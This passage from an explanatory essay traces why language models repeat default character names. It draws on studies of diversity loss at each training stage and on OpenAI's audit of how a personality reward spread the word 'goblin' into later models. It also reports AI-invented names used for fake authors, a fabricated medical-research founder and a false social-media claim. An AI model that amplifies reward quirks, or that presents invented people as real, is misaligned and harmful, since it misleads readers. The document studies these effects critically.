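If the reference model finds two answers equally likely, only the difference in reward separates them after tuning. GX-Chen and colleagues say a β of 0.001 is common. At that value, an answer with a reward just 0.1 higher becomes about 10^43 times as likely as the other. Judges rarely give two stories exactly equal scores, so with a penalty this weak, the tuned model would write only the highest-scoring kind of story.

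If the rewards are equal, the last term disappears and the answers keep their original ratio, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a second cause of collapse, because an answer that starts out rare stays rare even if it is just as good. Equal rewards are common in mathematics, where every correct solution usually receives a reward of 1.

If different names earned equal rewards, preference tuning would preserve the reference model's range of names. That would be good if the range were still wide, but if supervised fine-tuning had already narrowed it, preference tuning would not restore the lost names.

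*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of diversity to the form of the penalty. The objective above uses the *reverse* KL divergence, and the paper blames its "mode-seeking" behaviour. The *forward* version swaps the two distributions and is generally thought to cover more of the possible answers. GX-Chen and colleagues argue, however, that this belief comes from simple models that cannot represent several peaks at once. A flexible model can represent them with either penalty, so the shape of the optimum depends mainly on the rewards, the reference probabilities and β.

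The name with a probability of 1% illustrates their point. With the forward penalty, the optimum is

p(i) = β p_ref(i) / (Λ − R(i))

where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the same reward advantage of 0.2 and the same β of 0.05, the name ends up with a probability of 75%, about twice the 36% that it reaches with the reverse penalty. Changing the direction of the penalty would therefore make this particular collapse worse.

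*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty keeps the probability of every answer the reference model can produce above zero. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, which seems to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, but the proof rules out only a total collapse. The proof would still hold if a name had a probability of one in 10^43, which is too low for any reader ever to see it.

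GX-Chen and colleagues propose correcting the rewards with a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation. It sets a threshold for a good answer and picks one good answer that has a high probability under the reference model. Every other good answer receives the same reward as this one, plus a bonus that is larger for rarer answers. At β = 0.05, a name with a probability of 10% would need a bonus of 0.055 to become as likely as one at 30%. The optimal model then gives all good answers the same probability.

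### Collapse on the way to the optimum

The optimum describes where training would end if it ran to perfection. A model can also lose variety on the way there. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this for an objective that consists of the expected reward alone. They treat training as a continuous process in which the logit z(i) of each outcome changes at the rate

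dz(i)/dt = p(i) × ( R(i) − R_avg )

where R_avg is the average reward of the model's current answers. The factor p(i) is there because the model learns from answers that it generates itself. It generates a common name more often, so that name receives more of the updates. For two names, the ratio changes at the rate

d/dt log( p(1)/p(2) ) = p(1) ( R(1) − R_avg ) − p(2) ( R(2) − R_avg )

Suppose 40% of the answers are good stories about an Elias, 20% are good stories about a Walter, and 40% are bad stories. Good stories get a reward of 1 and bad ones get 0, so the average is 0.6 and each good story is 0.4 above it. The update for each name is its share of the answers multiplied by that 0.4, which gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for Elias and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for Walter. Elias's lead grows even though the judge has no preference between the names, and its larger share then makes its next update larger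 still relative to Walter's.

In Sinha and colleagues' equation, the drift between equally good names depends on the presence of worse answers, so their conclusion that collapse is inevitable even between equally good outcomes needs a qualification. If all possible answers have the same reward, each one's reward equals the average and nothing changes. The drift also slows as the worse answers disappear. Once only 1% of the stories are bad, the reward for good ones is just 0.01 above the average, so the updates become very small.

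The KL penalty also limits the drift. The optimum under this penalty preserves the original ratio between the probabilities of equally good names, so any lead Elias gained during training should shrink if training continues long enough. If training stops earlier, the lead can remain. A model could therefore become repetitive even if the optimum of its objective is varied. This cannot happen in the argument by GX-Chen and colleagues.

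In one experiment, Sinha and colleagues trained a program to move through a grid to either of two destinations with the same reward. There were 35 routes to one and seven to the other. They used *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a widely used method that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other. The program reached both destinations early in training, but by the end it nearly always went to the one with 35 routes. A name that suits many kinds of story could have a similar advantage over one that suits only a few.

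The language model Gemma 3 4B was also trained on three kinds of puzzle, each with several valid solutions. After ordinary GRPO with a KL penalty, its answers covered 16%, 32% and 10% of the solutions. None of the experiments involved fiction.

Their correction, *inverse probability scaling*, divides each answer's reward by the share of answers in the group with the same outcome. Suppose a group contains 16 equally good stories, eight with a hero called Elias and one with a hero called Walter. The correction multiplies the reward for each Elias story by 2 and the reward for the Walter story by 16. In practice a limit prevents extreme multipliers, and the setting that worked best in one test would reduce the 16 to 5.

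In theory, this makes the probability of each outcome proportional to its reward, so equally good names become equally common. In the puzzles, coverage rose to 44%, 90% and 61%. The reward for each story depends on the other stories in the group, unlike an ordinary reward, so it can discourage repetition. But no two stories are identical, so someone has to decide what counts as the same outcome. Grouping stories by the hero's first name would make the names more varied, but it wouldn't necessarily make lighthouses less common.

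Repeating the same preference tuning several times could help distinguish the two kinds of collapse. If the optimum is narrow, the runs should approach the same default name, and further training should strengthen that default. If the training path causes the collapse, the runs may end with different favourites when two names start with similar probabilities. With a KL penalty, a longer run should then restore some of the lost variety.

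### Would a judge reward a name?

A judge comparing two complete stories has little reason to care whether the keeper is called Elias or Walter. Either name could still become dominant if it is common in a kind of story the judge prefers.

Suppose that 5% of the reference model's stories are gentle lighthouse stories and that 40% of these have a character named Elias. Only 1% of the other stories do, so the name appears in about 3% of all stories. If lighthouse stories have a reward advantage of 0.2 and β is 0.05, preference tuning raises their share from 5% to 74%. The share of all stories with an Elias then rises to 30%, even though the name itself did not affect the reward.

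Under this explanation, tuning changes how often the model writes about lighthouses, but 40% of the lighthouse stories still have an Elias, as before. This indirect effect can't make the name more common across all stories than it is in the lighthouse stories. Researchers could test the explanation by comparing the names of lighthouse keepers before and after preference tuning. If Elias became more common among the keepers, either tuning rewarded the name itself or the judges favoured something more specific than lighthouses, such as a certain opening sentence.

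Voss's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are harder to explain this way. The request that always produced Marcus Chen asked only for a name, so there was no story to make that name more likely. Preference tuning may have acted directly on such short answers, where typicality bias would be strongest. The habit could also have come from supervised fine-tuning, or from longer texts in which Marcus Chen was a common name for a developer.

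The most direct test would be to swap the names. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measures how much a reward model depends on a feature by comparing pairs of answers that differ in that feature but are otherwise as similar as possible. This would be unusually easy with names, because researchers could replace Elias with Walter throughout a story and score both versions. They would have to repeat the swap in many stories, because a reward model might score Elias higher in a story set in a lighthouse and Walter higher in one set in an office.

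A difference in the scores would show that the reward model prefers a name, but not how much tuning amplifies that preference. The design used in *BA-DPO* (2026) could measure this. Each answer ends with a signature, and the reference model uses each group of names equally often. Simulated judges with known biases then choose between the answers, so any imbalance in the signatures after tuning must come from the preference stage. Using the same design with Elias and Walter would show how large a bias is needed to produce a default name.

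The one hint that preference tuning affects names at all comes from *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025), which lists the internal features that preference tuning amplified most in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. In the larger, 9-billion-parameter model, the top ten include a feature for proper nouns such as names and places. This may mean that the tuned model names more of its characters or is more specific about places. The finding doesn't show that the model prefers some names to others, since a model that gave every minor character a different name could activate the same feature.

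## At which stage of training does the variety disappear?

Some developers publish *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved after each stage of training. Researchers can give the same prompts to the base model and to the checkpoints saved after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference tuning and reinforcement learning, and see when the answers become more alike. Researchers who have done this agree that finished models are usually less varied than base models, but disagree about which stage causes most of the loss.

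### Early comparisons

Sil Hamilton, later the first author of the lighthouse study, used stories to look for mode collapse in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024). As Mozo Quesada and colleagues note, the method needs only a model's text, so it also works for models whose logits are private.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), Kirk and colleagues found less variety after RLHF than after SFT, both among answers to the same prompt and among answers to different prompts. Default names involve both kinds of loss, since the same names recur when a prompt is repeated and when the prompt changes.

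Later papers blamed different stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) mentions three of these papers. Peeperkorn and colleagues found the steepest drop at DPO when models wrote narratives, O'Mahony and colleagues blamed the reward step in creative tasks, and Dang and colleagues blamed SFT in reasoning tasks. Karouzos and colleagues object that none of the three examined how the content of the training data affected the result.

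### OLMo 3 at each stage

Karouzos and colleagues examined the effect of the data using OLMo 3 7B, which comes in three lines of checkpoints built on one base model. Models in the Think line reason before they answer, and their SFT data consists of about 2.3 million answers from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT data comes from more sources, including three GPT models. Both lines then go through DPO and reinforcement learning. The six models in the third line, RL-Zero, go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

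One of the 15 tasks was fiction. Each model wrote 16 stories for each of 500 premises from WritingPrompts, a collection of story prompts. Karouzos and colleagues turned every story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the average distance between stories with the same premise. They also used the embeddings to calculate an effective number of different stories, which is 1 if all 16 are identical and 16 if they have nothing in common.

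| Version of OLMo 3 7B | Average distance between stories | Effective number of stories (out of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.540 | 6.9 |
| Think, after SFT | 0.240 | 2.9 |
| Think, after DPO | 0.205 | 2.6 |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 0.199 | 2.6 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 0.276 | 3.2 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.225 | 2.8 |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 0.202 | 2.6 |
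| RL-Zero (six models) | 0.523–0.546 | 6.7–7.0 |

In both lines, more than three-quarters of the loss of diversity in stories had occurred by the end of SFT. Averaged over all 15 tasks, the Instruct line lost 38% of the base model's diversity by the end of SFT and another 23% at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the Instruct line's broader data shifted the sharpest drop to DPO, but this is true only of some tasks, such as summarizing news articles.

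The Instruct line is also an imperfect comparison because its SFT started from the Think model after its SFT, not from the base model. The broader data therefore restored a little of the variety that the narrower data had removed, rather than preventing the loss. The effective number of stories rose from 2.9 to 3.2.

The Think line matters most for names because its finished model appears to be the one Hamilton and Mimno call OLMo 7B Thinking, which named characters Elara by default. If names followed the same pattern as whole stories, most of the narrowing would have happened before the model was trained on any preference data.

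This would not rule out preference tuning as a cause. The teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, had already been through their own post-training. If they already had default names, SFT could have passed these on to OLMo, as happened in the small machine-written story collections. A student can therefore lose its variety during SFT even if the habit began during its teacher's preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

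The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories, so reinforcement learning doesn't always make fiction repetitive. But Karouzos and colleagues point out that these models received no reward for creative writing, which explains the result. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, their stories beat the base model's only about half the time, so the training seems to have left their fiction largely unchanged.

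Stories by the finished Think and Instruct models beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) seems to have found the opposite. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes West and Potts's finding as an advantage for base models on tasks that call for unpredictable output, including creative writing. Both results can be right, because comparing one story from each model shows which story is better but not how often a model repeats itself.

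Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. On most tasks this brought back no variety. Stories were a partial exception. The average distance rose from 0.199 to 0.245 in the finished model, still less than half of the base model's 0.540.

### Continuing human stories

Li and colleagues used a larger model, OLMo 32B, and had it finish stories by human writers. They took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of the text. The base model and the versions after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning then wrote five continuations from each cut.

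They measured three properties of the continuations:

- *Theme*: how unevenly the subject changes from one sentence to the next. A story that dwells on one subject and then jumps to another scores higher than one that moves in regular steps.
- *Emotion*: the share of sentences that express conflict, surprise or curiosity, or no particular emotion, according to an automatic classifier.
- *Style*: how much the writing varies, measured with embeddings designed to ignore the content.

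These are the results for theme and style in the *New Yorker* stories:

| Measure | Human | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of theme | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Style variance across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Style variance among continuations of one opening (base = 1) | – | 1 | 0.83 | 0.37–0.43 | 0.37–0.43 |

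The base model's style had six times the variance of the human writers' style, so some of the variety that post-training removes is erratic writing that few readers would miss. SFT brought the variance to slightly below the human level, and DPO then cut it to about half that level. By this measure, SFT removed most of the variety, but DPO caused most of the drop below the human level.

Training also pushed the mix of emotions past human levels. The share of sentences expressing conflict fell from about 47% in the base model to 7.5% after the last stage, compared with about 20% in the human continuations. Neutral sentences rose from about 13% to 45%, compared with 29% in the human continuations.

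Post-training also made the model less sensitive to the text it was continuing. The human-written *New Yorker* stories differ sharply in style from those in the other two collections, and the maximum distance between collections was 0.61 on the researchers' scale. For the finished model's continuations, the maximum was 0.01. A similar loss of sensitivity could explain why a default name appears in very different kinds of stories, although Li and colleagues did not look at names.

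Their experiment would be a poor test of names in any case. The main characters have normally appeared by 40% of the way through a story, so the model mostly reuses names that a human author chose. Li and colleagues expect larger effects when a model writes freely, because the human-written opening in their experiment fixes the tone and subject.

### Short factual answers

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, attributes the loss of variety to DPO. The experiments used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. For each of 200 questions, Liu sampled ten answers from each checkpoint and grouped those that shared enough two-letter sequences. A question counted as collapsed if all ten answers fell into one group.

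Liu followed this through the development of Zephyr, a model based on Mistral 7B:

| Stage | Collapsed questions | Average number of groups (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| After SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| After DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |

The evidence for blaming DPO comes mainly from the first column of figures, where the increase from 1.5% to 4.0% is only five questions, from three to eight. The average number of groups fell by about 0.6 at each stage, which suggests that SFT and DPO contributed equally. Another of Liu's measures, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, suggests that DPO had the larger effect. It fell from 1.175 to 1.055 nats at SFT and then to 0.776 at DPO (a nat is a unit like the bit, but uses natural logarithms).

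The pattern was different in a second series of checkpoints, from Llama 3.1 8B to Tulu 3. The average number of groups fell from 9.46 to 9.02 at SFT, then recovered to 9.31 after DPO and reinforcement learning. The final model was not detectably less varied than the base model. Liu had no checkpoint between DPO and reinforcement learning, so the recovery could have come from either stage.

Qwen3 14B collapsed most severely. Its average fell from 9.26 groups in the base model to 3.58 in the finished one, and 28.5% of the questions collapsed. But Qwen's developers have not released a version from after SFT but before later training, so it is not possible to tell which stage caused the drop. The argument about stages therefore depends on two other models, in which total collapse was rare.

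To help explain why names repeat, Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite Liu for the claim that SFT preserves diversity and DPO reduces it. This evidence doesn't apply easily to fiction, because Liu limited most answers to 40 tokens. In a test with 50 questions, the share of collapsed questions fell from 32% to 8% when Qwen could write up to 200 tokens. Two 640-word stories would rarely count as the same by this measure, even if both were about a lighthouse keeper called Elias.

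### SFT without preference tuning

Training a model only with SFT shows whether variety can disappear without preference tuning. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* with three of their own models, which had 0.6 billion to 2.5 billion parameters. Each model wrote stories that began with "Once upon a time". A language model then labelled each story with one word for each of eight attributes, including its location, genre and main character's name.

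Springer and colleagues calculated the entropy of each attribute and averaged the eight results. SFT reduced the average from 8.24 to 6.86 in the smallest model, from 8.47 to 6.64 in the middle one and from 8.56 to 6.88 in the largest. If the unit is bits, the drop in the largest model is equivalent to having about a third as many different values for each attribute.

In another SFT experiment, Springer and colleagues trained a model on selections of about 200,000 stories from SimpleStories, covering 5, 14 or 48 equally common topics. The fewer topics the training stories had, the fewer the model wrote about. In their other SFT runs, variety also fell as the number of training examples rose, and the models that predicted the SFT data best wrote the least varied stories. Ordinary next-token training should produce all of these results when the new data is narrower than the old.

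Larger models may lose more variety between their base and finished versions. Springer and colleagues compared the two versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 72 billion parameters. The larger base models wrote more varied stories than the smaller ones, but among the finished models, the larger ones generally wrote less varied stories. This may be because a larger model can fit a narrow set of examples more closely.

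In their experiments with one-sided training on cultural values, Dierking and colleagues used SFT on all three models, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They started each time from the original model rather than applying the methods one after another. Every method made the trained side dominant, and with SFT the models chose it on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data.

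The models also became worse at arguing for the other side when told to. They often could no longer recognize which answer matched the requested view, and further training on recognition alone restored much of their ability to argue for it. Repeating the same choices by default is therefore a separate problem from being unable to make others when asked, and counting default names measures only the first.

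### Data, model or measure?

The studies disagree less about the direction of change than about how to divide it between stages. For each measure, one can calculate how much of the total drop, from the base model to the last version tested, had occurred by the end of SFT:

| Study | Model | Measure | Share of the loss by the end of SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | OLMo 32B | Style variance across stories | 94% |
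| Karouzos and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B Think | Distance between stories with one premise | 88% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B Instruct | Distance between stories with one premise | 78% |
| Liu | Zephyr 7B | Number of different answers | 51% |
| Li and colleagues | OLMo 32B | Unevenness of theme | 50% |
| Liu | Zephyr 7B | Next-token entropy | 30% |
| Li and colleagues | OLMo 32B | Style variance among continuations of one opening | 27–30% |

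The choice of measure matters a lot. The three results from Li and colleagues come from the same model and the same stories, yet they range from less than 30% to 94%. Some measures also disagree on whether variety falls at all. Karouzos and colleagues also counted different word sequences, and by that measure the variety of the Think model's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so the finished model was telling similar stories in more varied words.

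Karouzos et al. and Li et al. both compared several OLMo outputs for one prompt, but obtained very different shares. This may be because SFT mostly narrows what the stories are about, while DPO mostly narrows how the model writes them. That is only a guess, since the experiments also differ in model size and in how much text the model received. If that guess is right, names are more likely to narrow during SFT, because they are probably part of the content.

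The data matters too, and the selections from SimpleStories are the most direct evidence. Differences between model families are harder to interpret. Zephyr and Tulu 3 differ in their base models, SFT data, preference data and final stages, and any of these could explain why only Zephyr ended up less varied.

A stage's share of the loss also depends on when the stage comes. DPO follows SFT, so it can remove only the variety that SFT leaves. In the Think line, DPO removes about 6% of the base model's variety in stories, or 15% of what remained after SFT. In the Instruct line, the figures are 9% and 18%. A model that went through DPO first might lose much more at that stage.

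Much of the disagreement about reinforcement learning comes from using one term for different kinds of training. Kirk and colleagues studied RLHF, whereas the last stage of training for the OLMo models mainly rewards answers that a program can check. That stage had little effect on their fiction. The Think line's average distance only changed from 0.205 to 0.199, and themes in Li and colleagues' experiment remained as uneven as before. This is consistent with the finding about RLHF, in which judges can reward a familiar kind of story.

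### The effect of the chat template

Another part of the apparent loss at SFT may come from the prompt's format. A chatbot receives its input in a *chat template*, which marks where the user's message ends and the answer begins. In *The Price of Format* (2025), Yun and colleagues found that chat templates themselves reduce the diversity of a model's output.

A likely reason is that the marker for the start of an answer appears mainly in post-training examples, so it strongly cues the model to write like them. The same model might write a more varied story if given only the story's first few words, with no sign that it was answering a user.

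Differences in prompt format complicate comparisons with a base model. Li and colleagues gave their base model the plain text of each story, but gave the other versions the text in a chat template with an instruction to continue it. They therefore treat the change from the base model to SFT as the combined effect of training and format. All the tuned versions received the same kind of prompt, so the template cannot explain why style variance fell so much between SFT and DPO.

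### The missing count of names

None of these studies reports how often a base model names a character Elias, or how that rate changes after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno collected stories only from finished models, although the earlier OLMo checkpoints are public. Counting the names at each checkpoint would be a simple way to help decide between the two main explanations of default names, but no one appears to have done it.

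Springer and colleagues came closest to measuring whether names become less varied after tuning. They compared base and tuned models, and the main character's name was one of their eight attributes, but they published only the average entropy for all eight. That average could fall because the stories had fewer genres and settings, even if the names stayed as varied as before. Publishing the entropy for names alone would fill much of the gap without requiring any new stories.

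A base model needs a different prompt from a tuned model because it continues text instead of following instructions. Given "Write a story", it might add "about a time you helped a friend, using at least 200 words", since "Write a story" often appears in school exercises. Researchers therefore have to supply the beginning of the story. Springer and colleagues gave their base models "Once upon a time" to continue, and asked the tuned models to write a story that began with those words.

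For a fair comparison, every checkpoint should continue the same opening as plain text. The tuned checkpoints should then continue it again in a chat template, with the opening placed at the start of their answer. Any difference between a checkpoint's plain-text and chat stories would be due to the format, and any difference between the plain-text stories of different checkpoints would be due to training.

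The choice of opening determines what the test measures. After "The clockmaker's name was", researchers could calculate the probability of Elias or Walter from the logits, without generating any stories. This would show whether training changed how the model names a given character. A looser opening such as "Once upon a time" would also let the model choose the setting and occupation, so the results would include indirect effects, such as a name appearing more often because the model writes more stories about lighthouses.

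If the collision probability is already high in the base model, that would support the explanation based on frequency in the original training text. A jump after SFT would suggest that the repetition comes from the examples the model imitated, and a jump after DPO would suggest that it comes from the judges' preferences. The comparison would also need a baseline of stories written by people, because a base model that switches between unrelated texts might use more names than a group of novelists would.

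The experiment would need only about 1,000 stories from each checkpoint to estimate the share containing a character named Elias to within about three percentage points. Hamilton and Mimno paid $180 for access to the models that wrote their 20,000 stories.

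## How does a rewarded word spread to other contexts, later models and the web?

Counting names at each checkpoint would show when a default name appears, but not why training favoured it. A developer can look for the cause directly in its training data and the scores each reward gave. OpenAI did this for a word its models used unusually often, and reported what it found in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

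### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, soon after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check for those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors. The company wasn't alarmed at the time. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, so it is hard to tell how many users would have noticed.

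The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that most mentions of goblins came from one personality setting. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" option added an instruction to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy answers made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as under all other settings combined. OpenAI argues that the word would have been spread more evenly if the model had simply picked up an internet trend.

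The instruction explained some of this, since it asked for playful language. To see whether training had also contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" to answers without them that the model had generated for the same task during reinforcement learning. Using the same task matters because some tasks, such as designing a fantasy game, call for goblins anyway. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

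OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were. With a weak KL penalty, even a small advantage could have been enough.

### From one personality to the others

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instruction. But OpenAI found that mentions of the words rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the instruction as with it.

A simple mechanism could produce this result, although OpenAI does not propose it. The same network produces the answers for every personality. If training adds a fixed amount to the logit of "goblin" whatever the instruction, the word's probability grows by about the same factor wherever it is rare. For example, a tenfold increase could take it from 0.1% to 1% in Nerdy answers and from 0.001% to 0.01% in the others, so the word would still be far more common in Nerdy answers.

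OpenAI also describes a loop through which the habit can reach later models:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a goblin.
3. The word becomes more common in the model's *rollouts*, the answers it generates during reinforcement learning.
4. Developers use some of those rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Training on these examples makes the model use the word even more readily.

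The fourth step lets a habit outlast the reward that caused it, because the next model learns the goblins along with everything else in the examples.

The evidence is better for some steps than for others. The comparison of scores and the rising mentions support the first three. For the fourth, OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, but it does not say how many. For the last step, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI never released with the Nerdy personality, mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. But GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected that model directly. Training one copy with the goblin examples and another without them would separate the two effects, but OpenAI reports no such test.

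In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, which had produced two-thirds of the goblins in GPT-5.4's answers, and goblins became less common. For later training, it removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. OpenAI had to choose those words carefully, because raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, while most mentions of frogs were relevant.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees testing it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's standing prompt to suppress them. The instruction reduces mentions of goblins without changing the model itself. OpenAI has also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want them.

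### Could the same thing happen to a character's name?

The goblins are a documented example of an indirect effect that could also explain default names. They became more common because they appeared in a style of answer that OpenAI wanted, although nobody there set out to reward goblins. In the same way, Elias could become more common if judges preferred gentle stories about lighthouses. The case also shows that a habit learned under one kind of instruction can appear under others, so a reward used only for literary fiction, for example, might affect the names in bedtime stories.

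But a goblin in a metaphor is optional, while a lighthouse keeper in a story usually needs a name, and some names are already fairly likely. The same change in a logit is therefore much more visible in the name. If training multiplied a word's odds by ten, a goblin's probability would rise from 0.1% to 1%, and most readers would still never see one, while the probability of a keeper's name could rise from 30% to 81%.

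The reason for the reward may also differ. A judge looking for playfulness might well give a higher score to an answer that mentions a goblin, but it has no obvious reason to prefer Elias to Walter. Names are also harder to remove than goblins, because a story without Elias usually needs another name, which could become the new default.

No developer has published a comparable audit for Elara or Elias, but any company that keeps its rollouts could easily run one. The company would take stories written for the same prompt, separate those with a heroine called Elara from the rest, and compare the two groups' scores from each reward. A difference would show which reward to examine first, but it would not prove that the reward favoured the name itself, because the Elara stories might differ in other ways.

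Outsiders can do something similar with public preference data. In *The Zero Body Problem*, Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) studied sensory language, such as words for sights, textures and movements. They compared human stories with those of 19 models on 12 measures and found that most models from the Llama, OLMo, Phi and Qwen families used less of this language than people did. They then examined a public Anthropic dataset that pairs each preferred answer with a rejected one. The rejected answers had more sensory language on eight of the measures and less on two, which suggests that preference tuning could have taught models to avoid it. This correlation doesn't show that these models learned from that dataset. Names in the preferred and rejected answers would be just as easy to count.

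### A family tree of models

OpenAI's loop runs from one of its models to the next. Hamilton proposes a wider version to explain why models from different companies have similar habits. "Model development today is like a big family tree," he told 404 Media, because developers generate much of their training data with other models, including competitors' models.

Hamilton traces the pattern to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Its conversations with users went into WildChat, a dataset that developers have since used to make other training sets. According to Hamilton, 166 of WildChat's one million conversations contain the name Elias, in the familiar lighthouse style. Models trained on WildChat copied the style, and developers spread it further by using those models to write new data. Hamilton compares this spread to that of a virus.

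Parts of this account are well supported. OLMo 3's reasoning models learned from answers by Alibaba and DeepSeek models, and small models picked up the name Elena Rodriguez from documents Claude wrote.

The evidence that WildChat was the source is weaker, because only 166 of its conversations contain the name Elias. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Walsh, 2026) found that over a third of more than 500,000 English WildChat conversations involved fiction. Even if all 166 were among these, Elias would appear in at most about one in 1,000 of the fiction conversations, compared with 26.5% of the stories that Hamilton and Mimno generated.

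The 166 conversations may not be independent either. Walsh found that a small number of heavy users dominate the fiction in WildChat, and some of them ask for versions of the same story over long periods. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, found the same habit of revision in public chatbot logs and reconstructed 24,291 trees of edited story prompts. One user with a favourite character could therefore account for many of the Eliases, and may have supplied the name.

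Copying alone cannot make up the difference. To reach 26.5% in four generations of models, the rate would have to grow about fourfold each time. Something would have to make the name more common between copies, and preference tuning could do that, as the Nerdy reward did for goblins.

The starting rate could have been higher in answers to bare requests, but there is little sign in the data for OLMo 3 that WildChat is unusually rich in lighthouses. By Hamilton and Mimno's counts, WildChat and datasets based on it supply at most 59% of the post-training stories that contain one of the 11 typical words, less than their share of all the post-training stories. GPT-3.5 may not have written all of these stories, since developers often keep the users' requests and have a newer model write the answers.

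404 Media reports that Hamilton, Mimno and Hicke had found the relationships between models in a 2025 paper, apparently *The Zero Body Problem*. That paper compares models but does not trace which of them learned from which. GPT-3.5 and the Llama, OLMo, Phi and Qwen models all used less visual and concrete language than human writers, which could be because the models are related, but the Gemini models used more. Hicke and colleagues attribute the shortage of sensory language to preference tuning that discourages it, and such tuning could make unrelated models alike.

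A single source doesn't explain the names very well, because models that share the lighthouse setting differ in the names they use most. The models may have inherited the setting from a common source and picked up the names later, or developers may have replaced the names but not the lighthouse.

Existing stories could test Hamilton's account that GPT-3.5 is the source. Another research group has published 206,226 stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from prompts on a Reddit forum, along with stories people wrote for the same prompts. If GPT-3.5 is the source, Elias and lighthouses should already be more common in its stories than in the human ones. A large difference would support the account, but a small one would be inconclusive because the prompts are more specific than "write a story".

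### Default names on book covers and staff pages

People also publish what chatbots write, often without changing the names. Max Read counted more than 60 books on Amazon connected with the name Elara Voss. Daniel May found Elias Thorne listed there as the author of cancer handbooks with alternative treatments, a guide to YouTube's algorithm, a book on Greek mythology and a psychological thriller, and wrote that no human writes all of those. 404 Media also found the name Elias Thorne given to a cynical archaeologist in a fantasy series, a musician who records birdsong, an 83-year-old sergeant major on YouTube and the late "wealthiest man in Ohio".

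The names of authors and characters can come from the same source. Brzozowski and Chung describe a pen name with a machine-written biography and 88 books on Amazon, in which Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen are recurring heroes. The same pair appears on the team page of a Spanish-language website about volcanoes that predates chatbots. The page now credits Vasquez with three months on the rim of Nyiragongo, a volcano in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and Chen with eleven eruptions on four continents. A clinic's website lists Vasquez as a therapist, with a portrait that Brzozowski and Chung traced to a free stock photo library.

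The searches returned 515 pages for the Claude pair, and 460 of these had both names in the title or description. Because the searches were for these names, that proportion doesn't show how common such pages are on the web. Some real people are called Elena Vasquez or Marcus Chen, so seeing one of these names is only a reason to check whether the person is real.

Some of the invented people have been put to more serious uses. In *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing*, Maiberg (2026) reports that Elena Vasquez was the supposed founder and lead methodologist of Research Gold, a company that sold AI-generated medical research as human work. The company removed her from its website after Maiberg wrote about it. The fact-checking site Snopes found another Dr. Elena Vasquez as the source of a false claim on Facebook that Alex Pretti, a nurse killed by US Border Patrol agents in January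 2026, had lost his job for misconduct.

### 1,655 papers from journals that do not exist

The largest documented collection is on Zenodo, an open repository run by CERN, the European physics laboratory. Anyone with a free account can upload a paper there and receive a DOI, the permanent identifier used to cite publications. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo for two journals, the *Journal of Functional Materials* and the *Journal of Computer Engineering*. They got 1,661 results, six of which were genuine papers from a real journal with a similar name.

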